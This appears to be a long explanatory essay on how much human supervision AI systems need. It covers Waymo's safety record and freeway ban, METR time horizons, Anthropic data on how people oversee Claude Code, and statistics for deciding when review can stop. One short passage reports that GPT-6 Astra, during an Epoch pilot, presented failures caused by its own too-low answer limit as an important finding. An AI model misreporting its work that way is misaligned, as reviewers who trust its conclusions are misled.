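Waymo's main fix was to have its cars ask humans for confirmation less often. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with dead traffic lights more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages, but they became a source of danger with a larger fleet. Removing some of the requests is much cheaper than hiring hundreds of assistants for a rare emergency, but it is safe only if the cars handle dead lights well on their own.

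The blackout also raises doubts about whether the cars were really "Level 4", which means that they never require a person to take over. Smith argues that a car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits for help, but arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. No company's supervision ratio includes the firefighters who move its cars, and Smith adds that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising the robotaxi companies.

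Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan in March 2026, but this should not count as a second case of overwhelmed assistants unless there is evidence that requests for help surged before the cars stopped. A fault in central software or a lost connection can also stop many cars at once, even when plenty of assistants are free. Extra assistants would help if the cause was a queue, but not if they could not reach the cars.

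### Fewer crashes, and a ban from the freeway

Blocked streets are a real problem, but the main fear about removing safety drivers was that more people would get hurt. For Waymo, the evidence strongly suggests the opposite. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's own analysis found 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common.

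Waymo chose the methods, including a large upward adjustment to the human crash rate. Many human drivers never report their crashes to the police, so Waymo assumed that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Independent researchers at IIHS found a similar advantage in earlier data. They studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81% lower for injury crashes. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

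Both comparisons set a driverless car against an ordinary human driver. They do not show whether Waymo's cars would have crashed even less with an alert safety driver on board. The results also belong to the cars together with their remote assistants, since nobody has tested the cars without that help. Still, this is strong evidence that a system can do without supervision while it keeps support. There is no comparable evidence for Tesla, because Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study to volunteer its driverless mileage. (How many miles a company needs to prove that its cars are safe is a question in its own right.)

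California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, despite the company's good record. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

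Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of problems with construction zones, and in June told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides later in the year, before the November incidents.

The ban is consistent with the safety record, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Safe driving on city streets at 25 mph does not show that a car can drive safely among road workers at 65 mph. In the terms used for other AI systems, freeways are a different part of the operating domain, so a company needs separate evidence before it removes the supervisor there.

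The work-zone incidents may also reveal a weakness that the San Francisco blackout did not, since the cars there requested help too often. If the cars on Highway 101 drove into the closure because they did not recognise it, they would have had no reason to request help. More remote assistants would not have stopped them, because only someone already watching could have intervened.

Waymo responded to the ban by pausing freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its driverless rides on city streets continue. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The state has set no date for a decision. Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

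## How much supervision do AI agents still need in software and office work?

Robotaxi companies keep their intervention rates secret. Companies that make AI agents for programming and office work publish more, but their figures measure different things and are easy to confuse. Some measure the length of task an agent can finish alone in a test. Others measure how long people let an agent run before they step in, or how much human work its output still needs. A user may stop an agent every few minutes even though it can finish a day's work in a test, or may let it run undisturbed for an hour and then spend an afternoon fixing its output.

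### Test tasks of up to 27 hours

The best-known test result is the "time horizon" published by METR, the research group that timed open-source developers in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent takes.

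To estimate a horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. (The horizon for a higher success rate is always shorter.)

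In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with 50% success. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, found slower growth, with the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or about every 4.3 months counting from 2023.

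The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would put the new result anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Long tasks are especially hard to time because few people have the time to do them for a test. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

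The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger achievement than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

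An agent working at its 50% horizon fails half the time, so its results need checking. Suppose an expert needs 27 hours for a job and redoes it by hand whenever the agent fails. If an automatic test can judge the result, the job takes 13.5 human hours on average. If a person has to review it, and review takes 27% as long as the job itself, as it did in GDPval, the average rises to 20.8 hours. The lower figure fits METR's new tasks better because a computer can check their answers, but much office work is closer to the higher figure.

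METR also tested models on some tasks that depend on judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard where success is vague or takes months to confirm, so agents tend to be strongest at the work that is easiest to check.

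### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to measure how well agents do their employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

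In a November follow-up, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. An average success rate would be a poor guide to how much supervision either job needs.

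Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Extending the chart with scores from another index implies that the best models in September could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this task length is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which are about 12 and 9 minutes.

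This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and METR's measurements two months later reached 27 hours only at 50% success, so the measured horizon at 80% must be shorter. The companies' figures could also be lower because some tasks were impossible, an objection Naam takes up in an addendum. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But even if METR's figure at 80% were only three hours, it would be 15 times OpenAI's. Naam is right that real work is messier than test tasks, and the 12 minutes is a better guide than the 27 hours for a manager who wants to leave an agent alone.

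### How long people let an agent run

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how people use agents. Its study of February 2026 covered millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

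People who trust an agent more also stop it more often, because they supervise it differently. A new user who approves each command (a human in the loop) can refuse a bad one when the request appears, and so has little need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned the requests off (a human on the loop) can correct Claude only by stopping it.

The switch to monitoring may not explain the whole increase in interruptions. If new and experienced users differed only in how often they chose automatic approval, the increase would require both groups to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions with automatic approval. A difference that large is possible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks or notice problems sooner.

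An intervention rate can go up while human work goes down. A person who approves 40 commands one by one makes 40 decisions, but only two if they let the commands run and interrupt twice. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. People stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. But in another 19%, they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

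On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to request approval in only 11%. Most of the time, therefore, Claude needed support rather than supervision, and it would still need that support if users stopped watching.

The longest 0.1% of Claude's turns also grew, from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic attributes the growth partly to users' increasing trust and ambition. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, noting that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. But METR's figure measures how long tasks take a human,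 while the 45 minutes is how long the agent runs. An agent that does five hours of human work in 20 minutes would not need a longer turn.

People oversee AI agents more closely on simple work than on complex work. Among companies that build on Anthropic's models directly, 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. A complex job probably has too many steps for anyone to approve each one, but its mistakes may also be harder to spot afterwards.

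These habits are already changing, because an automatic check replaced most approval requests for most Claude Code subscribers in August. They are also mainly programmers' habits. Software engineering made up nearly half of all agent activity on Anthropic's platform, while customer service, sales and finance each made up only a few per cent.

### Users who know the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per user message, and about 16 when it also did most of the planning.

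Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand. Users didn't need programming experience to count as experts. For example, an accountant who had never used Python qualified if they specified exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and noticed the case it got wrong.

| | Novices | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per message | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per message | 600 | 3,200 |
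| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

Novices reached "verified" success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of all their sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having written any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success almost as often as people in software jobs (29% against 34%).

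Experts let an agent do more between messages, but only part of that difference comes from expertise. After Anthropic adjusted for factors including the type and value of the work and the user's occupation, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per message, or about 41% more from bottom to top, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went wrong for other reasons could make a competent user look like a novice.

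The pattern still makes sense, because someone who knows what a correct result looks like can describe it at the start and recognise it at the end, and so has less reason to watch the steps in between. It also means an employer can't easily replace the expert with a lower-paid person who only clicks "approve".

### Human work that remains

By October 2026, Google DeepMind wrote most of its production code with AI, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure doesn't measure how much work people did, because "steer" could mean anything from writing one sentence of instructions to spending an afternoon on corrections.

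Bun, an Anthropic-owned tool widely used for running JavaScript programs, is an example of how little steering a very large change can need. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. By DeepMind's measure, a human steered the whole project. But to review all the code, the engineer would have had to read more than one line every second for 12 hours a day, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

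Translation suits this kind of supervision unusually well. The old program already does what the new one should do, so an agent can run the same tests on both and keep working until the results match. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, also rejects many common memory errors. People can keep using the old version until the new one passes. The remaining danger is that the new version behaves differently in a situation no test covers.

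Few office tasks come with a finished example to copy. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results as it would an employee's. In an October round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did match what Epoch would expect of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

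Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October result if an employee had submitted it, and that a person would have to find and fix each mistake. Some were hard to see. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which a reviewer who read only the conclusions might have believed.

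The failure on every task also results partly from how Epoch chooses tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always make AI seem to need constant help.

METR has tried to measure the remaining human work directly. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is about 45% less human work. The study covers only one task, and its result is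 easy to measure. But it compares the human hours needed for the same result, which is closer to what an employer needs to know than a time horizon is.

### Customer service and freelance projects

Customer-service AI agents hand some conversations over to staff, so their handover rate measures how much human help they need. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations. That left about a third for people, but the figure doesn't separate chats the assistant passed on from those that went straight to a person. If an airline's refund agent left the same share to staff, they would handle 333 of every 1,000 requests. At six minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, four times as much as in the earlier example with 80 handovers.

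A chatbot can also have a low handover rate while giving bad answers. The one that misled Jake Moffatt never handed him over to a person. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had lowered the quality of its service by focusing too much on cost, and it began recruiting human agents again. Both the technology and Klarna's use of it have changed since then.

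Freelance work looked much harder to hand over to agents. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. In 2025 results, when GPT-5 was a leading model, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, according to a reader's comment on the Epoch article. Agents have since improved so much that this figure is useful mainly as a starting point. The types of failure are more informative. About 36% of the failed projects were incomplete or malformed, which a client might notice at a glance. Another 46% were below professional standard, which may take a professional to recognise.

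### Features that reduce the human work

The length of a task is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. Bun's 535,000 lines of code needed one engineer for 11 days, while Epoch's staff had to correct a single cluttered graphic. Supervision depends more on whether someone can state the goal completely at the start and whether a computer can test the result. An agent also needs less supervision if it already has the information and access the job requires, since missing context was the most common reason users interrupted Claude. If mistakes are easy to undo, people can check the finished work instead of approving each step.

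Suppose an airline gives an agent two jobs. One is to move 20,000 old refund records into a new database, which would take an employee a minute per record. The other is to draft a new refund policy, which would take a manager ten hours.

| Human minutes | Move 20,000 records | Draft a policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write instructions | 60 | 60 |
| Answer the agent's questions | 15 | 45 |
| Check the result | 30 | 240 |
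| Make repairs | 15 | 180 |
| Total with the agent | 120 | 525 |
| Total by hand | 20,000 | 600 |

The figures are invented, but the reasons for the difference are realistic. A computer can compare every record with the original and add up the refunds in both databases, and the airline can keep the old database until the two match. The policy has no original to compare it with, so a manager has to think through how it would treat bereaved passengers, cancelled flights and people who try to exploit it, which is most of the work of writing a policy. With the agent's help, the records take less than 1% of the time they would take by hand, while the policy still takes almost 90%.

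## What would show that a system is ready to run without supervision?

When an AI system moves an airline's refund records, the airline can check every record against the original. Next month's replies to customers have no original to check against, so the airline has to decide whether to stop reviewing them based on the replies people have already checked. The number of checked replies it needs depends mostly on how much harm an error would do.

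### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent gets a fraction p of refunds wrong, and whether it gets one wrong has no bearing on the next. The chance that n cases in a row contain no error is (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.1%, a run of 3,000 clean cases would happen only about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. For any large number of clean cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about

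3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect record over 300 cases supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1%. With n cases, a single error raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n, so a test can allow for a mistake if it includes more cases. The airline should fix the number of cases in advance, because if it keeps extending a failed test, the system may eventually pass by luck.

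The earlier rule for when a check is worth its cost gives a sensible target. A $5 check that catches 80% of errors stops paying for itself once errors are rare enough:

| Loss per error | Check stops paying below | Clean cases needed | Cost of checking them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 6.25% | 48 | $240 |
| $10,000 | 0.0625% | 4,800 | $24,000 |
| $1 million | 0.000625% | 480,000 | $2.4 million |

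An airline could clear its agent for small refunds in an afternoon. For the most damaging mistakes, few companies will ever see enough cases.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this point about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A large company can now cover such distances, and Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. A single death, however, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so a test based on them requires far fewer miles. At the human rate Waymo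 uses, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without one would be enough.

All these figures hold only if the software stays the same. An airline that receives 1,000 requests a month and changes its agent's model every month never has more than 1,000 cases on one version, enough to support a claim of "below 0.3%" at best. The airline can save old requests and run each new version on them, which should catch many new faults. But a saved conversation cannot show how the customer would have responded to a different reply.

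Future cases must also resemble the audited ones. Only about one request in 2,000 comes from a bereaved relative, so the airline would need 50 years of audits to collect the 300 error-free cases that would support an error rate below 1% for that group. It would do better to write several hundred realistic requests from bereaved relatives and test the agent on those. Errors can also come in clusters. A broken link to the booking database might cause 500 wrong refunds in one afternoon, even after months of audits that found no errors.

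Finally, the upper limit on the error rate depends on how many errors the auditor notices. If an auditor catches only 40% of errors, 3,000 apparently clean cases provide as much evidence as 1,200 perfectly audited ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. If the auditor does no better than the testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, the limit is about 0.7%. An airline can estimate this catch rate by planting known errors among the audited cases, then correct for it. Some errors never reach the auditor, such as when the agent wrongly refuses a customer, who then gives up.

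### Errors over long tasks

The more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to fail. If every step must go right and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

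The table doesn't account for an agent repairing its own mistakes. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes fails at 0.5% of steps instead of 1%, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. An employer who cannot make each step more accurate may be able to add a test that exposes mistakes while the agent can still fix them.

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, the task lengths (in human time) at which agents reach a given success rate. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a human would take. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's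 and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p is

horizon at p = horizon at 50% × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

For the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90%, and just under 24 minutes at 99%. An agent that can sometimes complete a task requiring three days' work would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than half an hour.

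The 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of roughly six doublings. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote, an agent's 99% horizon would take about three and a half years to reach the length of today's 50% horizon. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months.

METR measures horizons at both 50% and 80%, which allows a test of the constant rate. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord. Those for GPT-5 are METR's results, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

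| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured 50% horizon | 59 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 80% horizon if the failure rate falls (k = 0.6) | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Measured 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |

The assumption of a constant failure rate was a fair approximation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but much too optimistic for GPT-5. Ord had dropped it by February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data found that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. The analysis used a curve with an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 when the rate is constant and is smaller when the rate falls. Its estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people.

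Compared with a constant rate, a falling failure rate means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, because more of the failures come early. With k at 0.6, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about four hours at 80% and less than a minute and a half at 99%. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. If that ratio held here, the 99% horizon could be anywhere from a minute and a half to about half an hour. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

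### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

A falling failure rate does not show that an agent becomes safer once it has got through the start of a job. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that time-horizon curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 61.5% of two-hour tasks and 54.8% of three-hour tasks. Calculated from those averages alone, the risk appears to fall from 25.5% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 11% in the third. The risk within each task stays constant, but the average falls because most of the hard tasks fail early and the tasks still running are mostly easy.

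Repeated runs help distinguish the two explanations. In this example, the agent would succeed twice in a row on 51% of two-hour tasks. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard, it would do so on only 38%.

Real agents show a similar split. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager should therefore look for the particular tasks an agent reliably gets right instead of setting one maximum task length. METR normally runs each task six times, but even six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, so identifying the reliable tasks takes more runs than that.

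Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a task get harder when more steps follow. In four experiments with two freely downloadable models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. The tasks were artificial, and the effect may be smaller in office work. Still, an airline whose agent has handled ten-step refunds without error should not assume that the agent will do even the first ten steps of a twenty-step refund equally well.

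### A staged release

No single test settles whether a system is ready, so a cautious company removes supervision gradually and collects evidence as it goes. The airline could begin with a shadow test, in which staff handle every request and the agent drafts replies that nobody sends. Where the staff and the agent disagree, a third person judges the replies without knowing which came from the agent. The agent can't harm customers at this stage, but the airline also doesn't learn how it handles customers who argue, lie or try to exploit it.

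Next, the agent drafts replies to real customers, and an employee must approve each one. At 1,000 requests a month, the airline will have the 3,000 cases it needs to show an error rate below 0.1% after three months, provided it keeps the same version of the agent and finds no errors. The airline should also plant some errors during this stage.

The airline can then let the agent send the replies it is confident about and pass the rest to staff. At first the airline might audit a tenth of the unreviewed replies, and fewer if those are good. Gaube and colleagues would describe this as replacing real-time oversight of each reply with systemic oversight of many. They add a third layer, compliance, whose staff can order changes such as retraining the model. It makes sense to give these staff the power to end the experiment, because the manager who promised the savings has a reason to continue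 it.

The airline should widen the operating domain only after that, for instance from $200 domestic refunds to $500 ones or to requests in Spanish. Each extension needs its own period of approval, but the original cases don't need to repeat theirs. Waymo expanded in this way. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that Waymo's first deployments kept safety drivers and stayed inside marked areas of suburban Phoenix, which has new roads, a street grid and mostly sunny weather. Driving there gave the company the data it needed for harder places. Skorburg contrasts this with AI agents, which companies release to the public with very broad abilities and much less reliability. An employer cannot change how a developer releases its model, but it can still start by using the model for only one kind of refund.

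Every stage needs a limit that, if crossed, returns the system to the previous stage. The airline should set it before there is a bad month to explain away. Going back also requires people who can still do the work. If staff take 1.5 minutes to approve each draft, the airline needs only 25 hours of their time a month to resume supervising 1,000 requests. A robotaxi company cannot put drivers back into 3,000 cars overnight, so the practical alternative is to stop operating in the setting where the problem arose, as Waymo did when it paused freeway rides.

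### Deferral on 10,000 cases

Most of the savings come from deferral, the middle stage of this process. Suppose the agent would get 400 of 10,000 refunds wrong if it handled them all. It is confident about 8,000 of them and gets 40 of those wrong, or 0.5%. It is unsure about the other 2,000 and would get 360 wrong, or 18%. Staff take six minutes per case and get 1% of the first group wrong and 3% of the second.

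| Arrangement | Human hours | Errors that reach customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 0 | 400 |
| Staff alone | 1,000 | 140 |
| Approval of every draft, reviewer catches 80% | 282 | 80 |
| Approval of every draft, reviewer catches 40% | 266 | 240 |
| Agent defers 2,000 cases | 200 | 100 |

(The approval rows count 1.5 minutes per draft and six minutes to redo each one the reviewer rejects, and assume that reviewers reject only bad drafts and redo them correctly.)

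Deferral takes less time and produces fewer errors than staff working alone, because the system and the staff each handle the cases they are better at. Approval by a very good reviewer lets through fewer errors than deferral but takes more time, while approval by a tired reviewer is much worse than deferral on both.

A stricter confidence threshold is not always safer. Suppose the airline lets the agent keep only its 6,000 most confident cases and sends another 2,000 to staff. The agent would have made 28 errors in those 2,000 cases, and staff make 20. The change doubles staff time, from 200 hours to 400, to prevent eight errors. The airline would have done better to use the extra hours on audits, or on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If staff were worse than the agent at those 2,000 cases, the stricter threshold would increase errors.

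This arrangement depends on the agent's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If the true error rate among the confident cases rose from 0.5% to 2%, 160 errors would reach customers instead of 40, but staff would see no more cases than before. To detect such a rise, the airline could audit 600 of the 8,000 confident cases and resume approval if it finds eight or more errors. At three minutes per case, the audit would take 30 hours. It would detect a rise to 2% about 91% of the time, and would raise a false alarm only about 1% of the time if the rate were still 0.5%. A threshold of three errors would catch nearly every such rise, but would raise a false alarm more than half the time if the rate had not changed.

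### An eye test without a specialist

One of the clearest cases of a regulator allowing a system to work without a person checking each result is in medicine. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, and no specialist has to read the images.

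Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and froze the software before the trial began. An independent reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed photographs and scans. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

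| | Target set in advance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the system detects | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the system clears | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The trial's design deals with most of the weaknesses of an ordinary track record. The software did not change, the patients and camera operators were like those expected in later use, and the reading centre could find errors that a doctor's office would miss. But only 198 patients had the disease, so the trial could not measure sensitivity very precisely. The plausible range is about 82% to 91%.

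The system could be ready even though its results look poor by the standards of the refund example. It misses about one in eight people with the disease, and about 4% of the people it clears in such a group would have it. But it should be compared with what would happen without it, and many people with diabetes never get the yearly eye examination they need. The disease also usually progresses slowly enough that a later test can catch a case the first one missed. Patients with a positive result see a specialist, so they still have human support, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit.

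Later trials measured whether the AI examination helps patients get tested. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their regular clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred. Adoption was still slow. Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of AI eye examination up to mid-2023, five years after the FDA's decision. Proof that a system can run without a specialist does not by itself get clinics to buy the camera, train staff and change their routines.

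### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried a different approach, collecting much of the evidence after launch. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health-technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes injections, pain drugs, and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may handle that class by itself. Even then, the system is meant to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

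If doctors reviewed 250 renewals in a class and found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1.2%, or below 1.5% if they catch 80% of errors. Either limit rules out frequent mistakes, but a 1.2% error rate would still mean 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. To support an error rate below one in 10,000, doctors would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding an error. Pooling classes helps only if they are alike. Twenty classes with 250 clean cases each would support an overall error rate below 0.06%, but any one class could still have a much higher rate.

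Doctronic's main published result before the pilot was that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The four disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.8%. Planning treatment is also a broader and probably harder job than renewing a medicine that a doctor has already chosen. But renewals are dangerous when the patient's health has changed, for example because of a new pregnancy or failing kidneys, and a system that relies on what patients report may not learn of the change. So 250 consecutive renewals from mostly stable patients are weaker evidence than 250 that include many patients whose medicine should be stopped.

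### When past behaviour is a poor guide

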